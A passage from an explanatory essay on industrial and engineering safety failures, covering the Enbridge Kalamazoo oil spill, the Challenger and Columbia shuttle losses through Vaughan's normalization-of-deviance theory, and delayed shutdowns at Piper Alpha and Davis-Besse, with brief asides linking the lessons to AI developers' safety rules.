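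People had been calling 911, rather than Enbridge, since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a gas leak, found none and left. Control room staff took their own lack of calls as evidence that the pipe was intact, without asking anyone in Marshall whether people had called there.

At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned Enbridge's emergency line to report oil in a creek, and at 11:18 the staff closed valves on either side of the rupture. They had detected the trouble within minutes and took one minute to act, but diagnosing it took more than 17 hours. There was no single point of no return, because each minute of pumping added about 7,600 gallons on average and stopping at any time would have reduced the spill.

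### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation, adopted after another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in March 1991. Staff in the Edmonton control room had attributed the alarms to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The pipeline spilled 1.7 million gallons. The rule required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they saw abnormal pressure or flow "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period".

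The rule was weak because any plausible "reason" could satisfy it. Column separation was one, and an analyst could offer it in two minutes, as happened on Sunday evening. The procedure for leak alarms had the same weakness, because it required a shutdown only if the analysis was unfinished after ten minutes. An operator who had a plausible explanation by then could treat the alarm as resolved, even if nobody had checked whether the explanation was true.

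A separate procedure for column separation was stricter. If the operator had not closed the gap within ten minutes, he had to stop the pumps, even if he knew, or thought he knew, what was wrong. Field staff then had to look for a leak before anyone restarted the line. During the first restart, the control room instead used a draft revision of this procedure, which started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to fill the gap. A colleague had used the draft once before, on a line that staff had deliberately drained into storage tanks, whereas on Line 6B the control room was assuming it knew why the line was empty.

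Staff broke the ten-minute rule partly because of the draft and partly out of habit. An operator told investigators that staff had got used to exceeding ten minutes because they often needed longer to close a gap. The NTSB concluded that the control room had developed a culture that accepted this. The federal pipeline regulator later cited Enbridge for 24 probable violations, 11 of which concerned failures to follow procedures during the shutdown and restarts.

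The rule would have limited the damage if the staff had followed it. At 396,000 gallons an hour, ten minutes of pumping is 66,000 gallons, about a tenth of what they pumped in during the two restarts. This assumes they would then have sent someone to look for a leak instead of trying again.

After the spill, Enbridge retrained its staff on the ten-minute limit and barred them from overriding approved procedures. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, without suggesting a cause. This should make staff less likely to be persuaded by a plausible explanation. But calling the alarm "false" had helped to get the line restarted, so it matters what analysts must check before they use that word. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has an exception for false alarms, which raises the same question of what must be checked first.

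### Explaining away, ignoring and carrying on

Operators explain an alarm away when they accept a harmless explanation for it and then interpret later evidence in light of it, even evidence that should count against it. On Line 6B they also tested the explanation by restarting the pipeline, which would close the gap with little harm if they were right but pump oil out of a broken pipe if they were wrong. When the pressure failed to rise, they concluded that they needed more pumps, so the test had little chance of changing their minds.

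The operators passed the leak alarms to analysts, discussed them with supervisors and did calculations to understand them. Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) describes three shifts of employees who "ignored numerous alarms", and reports that the agency's chair, Deborah Hersman, compared the staff to the bungling policemen of silent films. Canada's National Energy Board is more accurate in saying that Enbridge "repeatedly misinterpreted" the alarms. A louder alarm might help someone who isn't paying attention, but these operators were paying attention and would have explained a louder one the same way.

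Explaining away also differs from plan continuation, which means carrying on with a plan after changed conditions have made it a bad one. Pilots call this "get-there-itis". A typical case is a pilot who navigates by sight and flies on into cloud instead of turning back. People may continue because they have already put time and effort into the plan, or because they don't want to seem uncommitted to the team's goal.

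Accident figures suggest how dangerous this can be. According to the Nall Report, a review of general aviation accidents (roughly, private and other non-airline flying), about 4 percent of accidents are related to weather, but they account for more than 25 percent of deaths. On average, then, weather accidents kill about eight times as many people per accident as other accidents do. However, not every weather accident involves a pilot who should have turned back, and the figures leave out pilots who flew on and landed safely.

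Plan continuation played some part on Line 6B, since the staff had a delivery schedule and wanted to resume pumping. But they gave up the attempt twice when it wasn't working. They held on to their diagnosis much longer than to their plan, and it gave them a reason to start again. A pilot can fly on into cloud while knowing that the weather is bad, whereas the Enbridge staff thought the pipe was intact.

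Other pipeline operators have also been slow to recognize leaks. In 2005 the NTSB reviewed 13 accidents on pipelines carrying hazardous liquids and found that operators recognized the leak late in 10 of them. Because the review covered only accidents, the proportion may be lower among leaks in general. The review also doesn't show how many of the delays came from explaining alarms away.

### In the operators' defense

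The staff had good reason to suspect column separation at first, because it was a common cause of leak alarms. The second analyst said that it accounted for three of the five calls he received in a typical 12-hour shift. Few of the operators and shift leads involved had ever experienced a rupture. They practiced for leaks on a simulator about once a year, but the simulator did not include alarms from the leak detection software.

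They also had no instrument that could show directly whether oil was leaving the pipe. The only flow meter on the main pipe between the two ends of the line was at Marshall, so the software had to calculate the balance over sections more than 100 miles long. For most of the first restart, the software also used the wrong pressures for Niles, where the valves were closed for the inspection tool. The second analyst knew this and had some reason to distrust the software.

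Confusion over who was responsible for checking for a leak made things worse. The operators relied on the analyst's verdict to decide whether there was one. The second analyst told investigators that his job was to judge whether the software was working, and that the operator was responsible for examining the pressures for signs of a leak. Each could therefore think the other had ruled out a leak.

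This defense is stronger for Sunday evening, when the operator had a few minutes of confusing readings during a planned shutdown, than for the restarts. Column separation was common across Enbridge's network, but records showed only three alarms attributed to it on Line 6B in the previous year, and none near Marshall. Distrust of the software also did not justify dismissing the pressure readings or the missing oil.

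### Checks that could tell a leak from a gap

The operators needed a check that would give different results for a harmless gap and a rupture. Another leak alarm couldn't do this, because both would set it off. Several other checks could have helped, and the control room already had most of the data for them:

| Check | Expected with a harmless gap | Expected with a rupture | On Line 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
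| Height of the ground | A hill or other high point | Any terrain | Fairly flat around Marshall |
| Pressure during the shutdown | Too little to keep the oil liquid | Enough at first, then a sudden drop | Adequate until about 5:58 p.m., then zero |
| Pressure after pumping | A rise once the gap is full | Little or no rise | Almost none, after pumping in far more than the estimated gap |

The pressure record for Sunday evening was probably the best of these. It was available before the first restart, and checking it could not spill any oil. One of Enbridge's procedures called for this check if pressure failed to spread along the line during a start. If the line had held enough pressure during the shutdown, the operator had to treat the problem as a confirmed leak. The operator on the third shift reviewed the record within about two hours of starting work, which prompted his shift lead to ask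 about walking the line.

Another procedure required the staff to assume a leak if the amounts of oil entering and leaving the line differed by more than 10 percent. The difference after the first restart was 83 percent by their own figures. Some oil would also have gone into filling a harmless gap, so this check was less conclusive, but the procedure made no exception for that.

They could also have asked someone to look. At 6:10 a.m., more than an hour before the second restart, an electrician asked the operator whether anyone had phoned Marshall. The answer, according to the NTSB, was that the control room wanted to see what was happening from its end first. The second restart then added roughly 260,000 gallons to the spill.

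## Normalization of deviance: Challenger and Columbia

The Enbridge staff explained away a leak in one night, but an organization can also get used to a fault over several years by repeatedly judging it acceptable. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from such a case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket had failed and let hot gas escape. The boosters burned solid fuel, which nobody can shut off after ignition, so the only way to halt the flight in time was not to launch.

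The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The commission, led by former attorney general William Rogers, blamed poor communication and managers who had come to accept a known fault. Vaughan studied the same records for about ten years and concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

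### How a fault becomes normal

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence of decisions that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, and treat it as a sign of danger.
2. They investigate the cause and calculate how bad the damage could get.
3. Engineers and managers agree that the risk is acceptable within some limit.
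4. The next flight returns safely.
5. The decision becomes a precedent. Damage of that kind no longer worries anyone much, and the next round starts from a wider tolerance.

An organization can drift from its original standard without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Each decision can look reasonable compared with the previous one, even when the latest would have shocked the people who wrote the standard. Outsiders often see this drift more easily than insiders do.

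Vaughan gives three reasons why this went on for so long at NASA. First, the decisions built up a shared belief that the fault was an acceptable risk. Second, engineers and managers accepted tight budgets and schedules as part of the job, so compromises between cost and safety seemed normal. Third, the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was. Before each flight, engineers at the lowest level of review might argue all day over thick packets of charts, but the top-level review covered only two pages in ten minutes.

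### The booster seals, 1981 to 1986

Thiokol shipped each booster in segments, and workers joined them at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each of these "field joints", with putty to protect them from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burning was a fault by the original standard.

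A test in 1977, before the shuttle first flew, showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close more tightly. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, argued for a redesign. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup for such parts, so managers waived this requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many of them still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

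On several flights, damage to the rings changed what NASA and Thiokol were prepared to accept, or should have changed it:

| Flight | Ring temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First burning of a primary ring, 0.053 inch deep | No mention at the next flight's readiness reviews |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Burning in a field joint and a nozzle joint | A calculated limit of 0.090 inch, with more burning expected |
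| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat on one backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring burned 0.171 inch deep and never sealed, and its backup burned too | A launch constraint, waived for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas past the primary ring in two field joints | No mention at the next flight's top-level review |

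The decision after flight 41-B shows the cycle most clearly. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of an O-ring, and in the laboratory a ring missing 0.095 inch still held the pressure. On the basis of this margin of about 5 percent, NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The engineers had done real work on the problem, but they had replaced a standard of no damage with one that allowed up to 0.090 inch of erosion.

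Fourteen months later, flight 51-B broke that standard too. The burn was nearly twice the calculated maximum, because the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed first, and this one never had. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. But he and his colleagues soon attributed the failure to the preflight check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that didn't seal, while at 200 pounds the air would blow through the putty and expose the bad ring. They raised the pressure, and Mulloy waived the constraint for Challenger's final flight and each of the six flights before it.

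This remedy probably made the burning more common. The air blew holes in the putty, and the holes focused hot gas onto the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12 percent of flights when the check used 50 pounds of pressure, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer both told the Commission that they had known about this effect. It was defensible to prefer a burned ring that sealed to an intact one that might not, but that choice made burned rings a routine result of the safety check.

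By then some engineers had stopped accepting the risk. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned the company's vice president of engineering that if a field joint had the same problem as the joint on 51-B, it would be "a jump ball" whether it held. Thiokol set up a task force, and in October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" He came to believe the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint, but later admitted that he had not told the right people.

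In August, however, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of the damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although no fix existed. A Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, had drafted the request, and when Rogers asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff marked the problem closed anyway, five days before the launch. As a result, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

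### The teleconference

On January 27 forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time the next morning. The coldest launch had been 51-C, with the rings at 53°F, and more soot had passed its primary rings than on any other flight. Thiokol had since tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back as the gap around it widened. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. In flight, the joint opened in well under a second. The test suggested that the backup ring was unreliable even on a mild day, and that cold would make the rings much slower to spring back.

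Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, starting at about 8:45 p.m. Their vice president, Robert Lund, told the managers that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F. Witnesses described what followed in detail to the Presidential Commission, though they were recalling it after the accident.

Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying, and he objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Others remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He said he might have used some of those words but had been asking whether a 53°F limit made sense. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

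NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the parts himself and that the cold flight's soot was far worse. He was right that the amount of soot mattered as well as its presence, but he had only two flights to compare and no measurements that would settle the argument.

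At about 10:30 Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus took about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, until both felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

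At 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the managers' reasons for launching. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. In the caucus, the managers had relied on a test in which an O-ring sealed even with 0.125 inch cut out of it. Hardy had argued earlier that the backup ring would be in position to seal. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because Thiokol, which had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, had to prove that evening that it was not. He said that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Only one of the six field joints failed the next day, so a prediction that all six would fail would have been wrong about five of them. The engineers could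 show, however, that nobody had flown in such cold and that the trend looked bad.

The people with authority over the whole launch never heard about the argument. At about 11:30 Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard only that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch.

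### The flights without damage

During the call, the participants looked at the flights with damaged rings and asked whether those flights had been colder. Seven flights had ring damage in the field joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four were cool and three were warm, which doesn't suggest that temperature matters much.

But they had left out the flights on which nothing went wrong. With these included, the Presidential Commission's records look very different:

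| Ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

Every cool flight had damage, compared with about one in six warm flights. (The commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one were lost at sea and couldn't be inspected.) The damaged flights were spread evenly across temperatures only because NASA had flown much more often in warm weather. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the case to warn students against judging a trend from only part of the data.

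We can check how likely this pattern would be by chance. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 1/253

However, all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak check on the field joints, and the higher pressure could itself have caused the damage. Counting only the 15 flights after that change, six of which had damage, the probability is 1 in 91. That is still small, but it somewhat overstates the evidence for the temperature theory, because we chose where to divide cold from warm after seeing the results.

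In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is the temperature, p(t) is the probability of damage at that temperature, and the data determine a and b. If b is negative, damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They fitted the curve both to the number of damaged rings on each flight and to whether a flight had any damage, and found strong evidence that temperature mattered.

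A burned ring may still seal, so damage does not always lead to disaster. They therefore also carried out a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the successive failures that a catastrophe requires. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have cut this to about 2 percent.

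The 13 percent figure is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, and the data can't show whether the curve keeps its shape at temperatures that low. But the case for waiting doesn't depend on the exact number. Even a risk of a few percent was far too high to accept just to spare NASA some expense and embarrassment from a postponement.

These estimates also show that a safe return is weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 2 percent chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 62 percent of the time (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62). Even with a 13 percent chance of disaster, Challenger would probably have come back, and the people who wanted to launch could have cited a successful flight at 31°F the next time an engineer worried about the cold.

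### Misconduct or conformity

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the verdict that the managers knew, or should have known, about the hazard in the joints and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

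Vaughan began with much the same view. She picked Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct, and took more than a year to discover that NASA's rules allowed the actions she had thought broke them. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review, but the commissioners were angry that Mulloy had "waived" the launch constraint, as though he had brushed it aside. A written NASA procedure also required engineers to decide whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too.

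She also argues that the commission's evidence was one-sided. It had three months to investigate, and of the 15 working engineers on the conference call, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. She found that engineers and managers had mostly agreed over the preceding years. Even Boisjoly had accepted that the boosters were safe enough to fly under normal conditions. NASA was also willing to delay flights and often did, and the engineers who objected to Challenger's launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay.

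Vaughan's explanation still includes schedule pressure, but she describes it as so familiar that people hardly noticed its effect on them. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost money, whereas a burned ring "didn't have serious economic consequences." This fits what Mulloy chose to tell Aldrich the night before the launch.

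Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to the argument. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He has a point. He and his colleagues had the same training and employer as the managers and worked under the same schedule, but they reached the opposite conclusion, and their dissent is hard to explain by a shared culture.

In places Vaughan is also too generous to NASA. She says that no rules were violated, but the Presidential Commission found that Marshall had violated NASA's reporting requirements by not telling the managers above it about the launch constraint. She criticizes the commission for reporting that Ray called the design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly, along with a 1979 memorandum, which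 Ray drafted for his superior to sign, that calls Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable".

Her account fits the years up to early 1985 best, when most of the people involved thought the problem was under control and had calculations to support that view. It fits the later period less well, because flight 51-B had contradicted the calculations, several engineers had said so in writing, and on the last evening the specialists explicitly advised against the launch. Long habit may explain why Mulloy found their advice unconvincing, but it's a weaker excuse for not telling Aldrich about it.

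### Similar failures

Normalization of deviance is easy to confuse with other failures, such as deliberate rule-breaking. People who knowingly break a rule usually have a reason to hide it, but the NASA managers signed and filed their waivers, which suggests they did not think they were doing anything forbidden.

Enbridge's ten-minute rule shows that the line isn't always clear. Strictly speaking, the control room staff knowingly broke a rule when they kept pumping for more than ten minutes. But they did it openly, with their supervisors' approval, and had got used to it, so people can knowingly break a written rule and still regard this as normal. A more revealing test is whether they thought anyone would object, and by that test most of what happened at Enbridge was normalization. The analyst's advice to call the alarm false is harder to classify. If he believed the alarm was false, he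 made a mistake, but if he said it only to avoid asking management for permission, he was evading a rule.

Engineers at NASA and Thiokol inspected the O-rings after each flight, ran tests and briefed their superiors, so they were not complacent. They might have done better to analyze less and ask more often why a part that was never supposed to burn kept burning.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the way members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Groupthink may partly explain the silence at the end of the conference call. But the engineers had argued openly for two hours before that, and in earlier years they seem to have agreed because they believed the analysis.

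NASA launched the shuttle without estimating the probability that the joint would fail, so it was not taking a calculated risk. Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette is therefore slightly inaccurate, because a roulette player knows the odds. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the accident partly to NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities, and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which examined how NASA ranked its hazards, used the old O-ring data to demonstrate such a calculation.

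### Columbia

After Challenger, Boisjoly argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that the two organizations had not adequately reconsidered how they assessed risk. Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again short of money and under pressure to produce, and she expected another accident.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the damaged wing caused the shuttle to break up when it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1. All seven crew members died.

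The foam's history was much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, which carried the crew. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which it had pictures. The orbiters kept returning with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem.

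Columbia's engineers had days, while Thiokol's had only one evening. They saw the strike on film the day after launch but couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing. The Board identified three requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, which the military might have been able to take. Managers did not pursue them, and canceled one that was already under way. They wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were needed, which was hard without knowing how bad the damage was.

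Refusing the pictures was in one way a worse decision than launching Challenger. Postponing a launch costs money even if the alarm turns out to be false, but taking a picture would have cost little and might have settled the question. Managers doubted that the crew could do anything about a damaged wing anyway. In a study for the Board, NASA later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had understood the damage early enough. The rescue would have been risky and rushed, so we can't say that the pictures would have saved them.

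After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, and the seals never destroyed another shuttle. But the agency had not learned to treat other accepted faults with more suspicion. "I can't believe we did this again," a woman in tears told Vaughan at a NASA luncheon after the Board reported.

The Columbia accident is good evidence for Vaughan's theory because she published the theory seven years earlier. The Board's agreement with her is weaker evidence because she advised its investigation, which drew on her work.

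### What Vaughan's theory cannot predict

Vaughan foresaw another accident, but she could not say when it would happen or which part would cause it. Between Challenger and Columbia, 87 shuttle flights returned safely. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same danger category as the booster joints, and NASA accepted some risk on all of them. Someone looking for normalized faults in 1995 would have found many but could not have told from the theory alone that the foam would cause the next fatal accident.

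It's also hard to distinguish normalization from ordinary learning as it happens. Engineers often find that their first standard was too strict and relax it for good reasons, as AI developers also do. Vaughan herself writes that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change." If so, accepting an anomaly isn't in itself a sign of danger. A better sign is that people keep going after a result contradicts the reasoning behind the current limit, as they did after 51-B. That result was a reason to ground the shuttle and investigate, but it didn't show that the next flight would fail, and six more flights returned.

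We also don't know how often normalization ends in disaster, because Vaughan and the Columbia investigators both started from an accident and worked backward. This approach leaves out organizations that relaxed their standards and had no accident, which is the same mistake as looking only at the flights with damaged O-rings.

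## Who may stop, at what cost and on what proof: Piper Alpha and Davis-Besse

Thiokol's engineers recognized the danger to Challenger but could not stop the launch. People who suspect danger may lack the authority to halt a system, or think they lack it. They may also hesitate because a halt is sure to cause losses while the harm is only possible, or because someone demands proof of danger that they can't supply.

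Authority and cost were obstacles to shutting down at Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded and burned on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Two neighboring platforms kept pumping oil that fed the fire. Cost and proof were the obstacles at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant. In 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run longer. Workers later found that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid held and nobody was hurt.

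### The platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen, Scotland. The oil company Occidental ran it and a neighboring platform, Claymore, while Texaco ran a third, Tartan. All three sent oil through a shared pipeline to the Orkney Islands. Separate gas lines connected Piper to Claymore, Tartan and a pumping station called MCP-01.

At about 9:45 p.m. a pump stopped on Piper. It had been injecting condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the oil line. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, all three platforms would have had to shut down if both this pump and its spare were out of action. The night crew apparently started the spare, not knowing that maintenance workers had replaced its relief valve with a loose cover plate. Condensate leaked out and exploded at about 10 p.m.

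Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had little physical evidence of how this happened. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, note that most of it sank and that none of the platform's senior managers survived. The timing of the main events is clearer:

| Time (p.m.) | On Piper Alpha | On Tartan and Claymore |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | First explosion, followed by an oil fire | Production continues |
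| 10:04 | Radio operator begins sending distress calls | Production continues |
| 10:20 | Gas line from Tartan bursts | Both managers know of the explosion and fire |
| 10:40 | Fire continues | Tartan begins shutting down oil production |
| 10:50 | Gas line to MCP-01 bursts | Claymore still producing oil |
| 11:00 | Fire continues | Claymore begins shutting down oil production |
| 11:20 | Gas line to Claymore bursts | Shutdown under way |

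Piper's own control room operator, Geoff Bollands, pressed the emergency stop button right after the first explosion. But a valve on Piper's oil export line seems not to have closed tightly. Claymore and Tartan were still pumping into the shared pipeline, and some of their oil flowed backward to Piper. It poured out of a broken pipe and burned near the gas lines until they burst.

### Who could have stopped the oil

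The managers of the neighboring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, probably had the authority to stop pumping, although Chemical Processing's *Piper Alpha Disaster* states that neither platform did. An inquiry into the 1965 loss of the Sea Gem drilling rig had recommended that every rig have one person with unquestioned authority, like the master of a ship. A 1971 law then required each British offshore installation to have a registered manager in charge. The managers of Claymore and Tartan were responsible for their platforms' safety, and a manager with that responsibility would normally be able to stop production.

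Those in charge of the Tartan and Claymore platforms chose to keep producing oil and wait for orders from Aberdeen. They could see the fire but could not contact Piper Alpha, because the explosion had knocked out its communications. After learning of the fire, Tartan's crew took about 20 minutes to begin shutting down oil production. Claymore's took about 40, even though the same company ran Claymore and Piper Alpha.

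This is an example of diffuse authority, in which several people can each stop part of a system and each has a reason to wait for someone else. Each manager was in charge of one platform, but neither was in charge of the shared pipeline. A manager might reasonably have assumed that Piper had isolated itself, or that someone onshore knew more about the fire than he did, and he would have to explain the lost production if he shut down for nothing. A law that puts one person in charge of each installation may not be enough when the danger comes from the connections between installations.

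Ordinary workers had even less authority. Tombs, in *Piper Alpha* (1990), written before Cullen reported, points out that British offshore workers had no formal right to stop a job, while Norwegian workers did. A former Occidental manager described a welder on Piper who refused to light his torch the day before the disaster because he smelled gas. A safety officer eventually let him stop. His refusal may have prevented an explosion, but it did not lead to a wider investigation.

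Authority also broke down on Piper itself, where the manager never ordered an evacuation. At least 81 men died in the main accommodation block, where they had taken shelter. The survivors all reached the sea however they could, some by jumping from the helicopter deck. An order might not have saved everyone else, since smoke and fire had quickly cut off the helicopter deck and the lifeboats. But the longer the men in the block waited, the less chance they had of escaping.

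### What an earlier shutdown would have changed

An earlier shutdown by the neighboring platforms could have removed some of the fuel but not most of it. The gas lines held so much gas under pressure that they would have taken hours to empty, as a report commissioned by Occidental had warned in 1986. Macleod and Richardson conclude that faster venting from the other platforms would almost certainly not have averted the disaster. But stopping the flow of oil earlier would probably have made a difference, because the oil fire was heating the gas lines.

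SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind major accidents, summarizes Cullen's view that the Tartan gas line would probably have burst later if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before 10:20. He was less sure about the effect of a shutdown after that, because the burst line was by then feeding the fire with gas.

The managers learned of the explosion only shortly before 10:20, so they had at most a few minutes to stop the oil, and oil already in the pipeline would have kept flowing for a while. Their decision to wait for Aberdeen was a serious failure, but it probably contributed less to the platform's destruction than the 40 minutes suggest. To have a good chance of delaying the first rupture, they needed to stop when Piper sent its first distress call or when they lost contact with it. Acting on the distress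 call would have given them about 16 minutes.

A later shutdown might still have saved lives. Around 187 men had not left the platform by 10:50, though many were already dead. If stopping the oil had delayed the remaining ruptures, some of those still alive might have had longer to escape. It is impossible to say how many, because Cullen was uncertain about the later ruptures.

### Fire pumps on manual

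Piper Alpha had pumps that should have started automatically and sprayed seawater on a fire. On the night of the disaster, the crew had switched the diesel pumps to manual, which disabled the system. Macleod and Richardson report that the platform's own system applied no water. Two men put on breathing apparatus and went to start the pumps by hand, and nobody saw them again.

The crew switched the pumps to manual to protect divers, who might be sucked toward the intakes if the pumps started. This had happened to one diver a few years earlier, and he survived. The danger existed only near the intakes, which also had protective grilles. Claymore left its pumps on automatic unless divers were working close to them. On Piper, divers were in the water for about 12 hours a day in summer, so the pumps were on manual much of the time.

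Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports Cullen's finding that this practice was peculiar to Piper and continued even though an audit had recommended changing it. An injured diver was easier to imagine than a fire nobody had yet seen, and the platform's managers gave too much weight to the risk to divers. Claymore's rule dealt with both risks, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Working pumps might not have saved the platform either. The explosion may have damaged the pumps or the pipes they supplied, and scale had blocked many of the spray heads. Water would not have put out the oil fire, but it might have cooled the gas lines and delayed the first rupture.

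### The shutdown that Occidental skipped

The decision to keep Piper running that summer was much less hurried. Steve Rae, a survivor, told a National Academies workshop that the platform normally closed for three to six weeks in summer so that workers could test the safety valves and do construction work. In 1988, he said, demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider closing it. So workers removed a relief valve for testing while the platform was still producing.

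Rae's account is one survivor's view of the company's motives, but the sums were certainly large. He said the platform produced 320,000 barrels a day at its peak in 1979, worth $5 million. By July 1988 it was producing just under 125,000 barrels a day, worth about $2 million at the same price. Stopping production for three to six weeks would then have cost about $40 million to $80 million in revenue. The true cost would have been lower, because the oil could still have been sold later.

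The planned shutdown would certainly have imposed this cost on Occidental, but it might have prevented nothing. In most years, anyone who judged it by whether an accident happened would have thought it a waste. But continuing to produce was uncertain too, because it risked a disaster, which eventually cost an estimated £2 billion.

### The order that the NRC shelved

At Davis-Besse, the NRC had clear authority to close the plant. It was concerned about cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that let the control rods pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle could break and let cooling water escape. Inspectors could look for such cracks only while the reactor was shut down.

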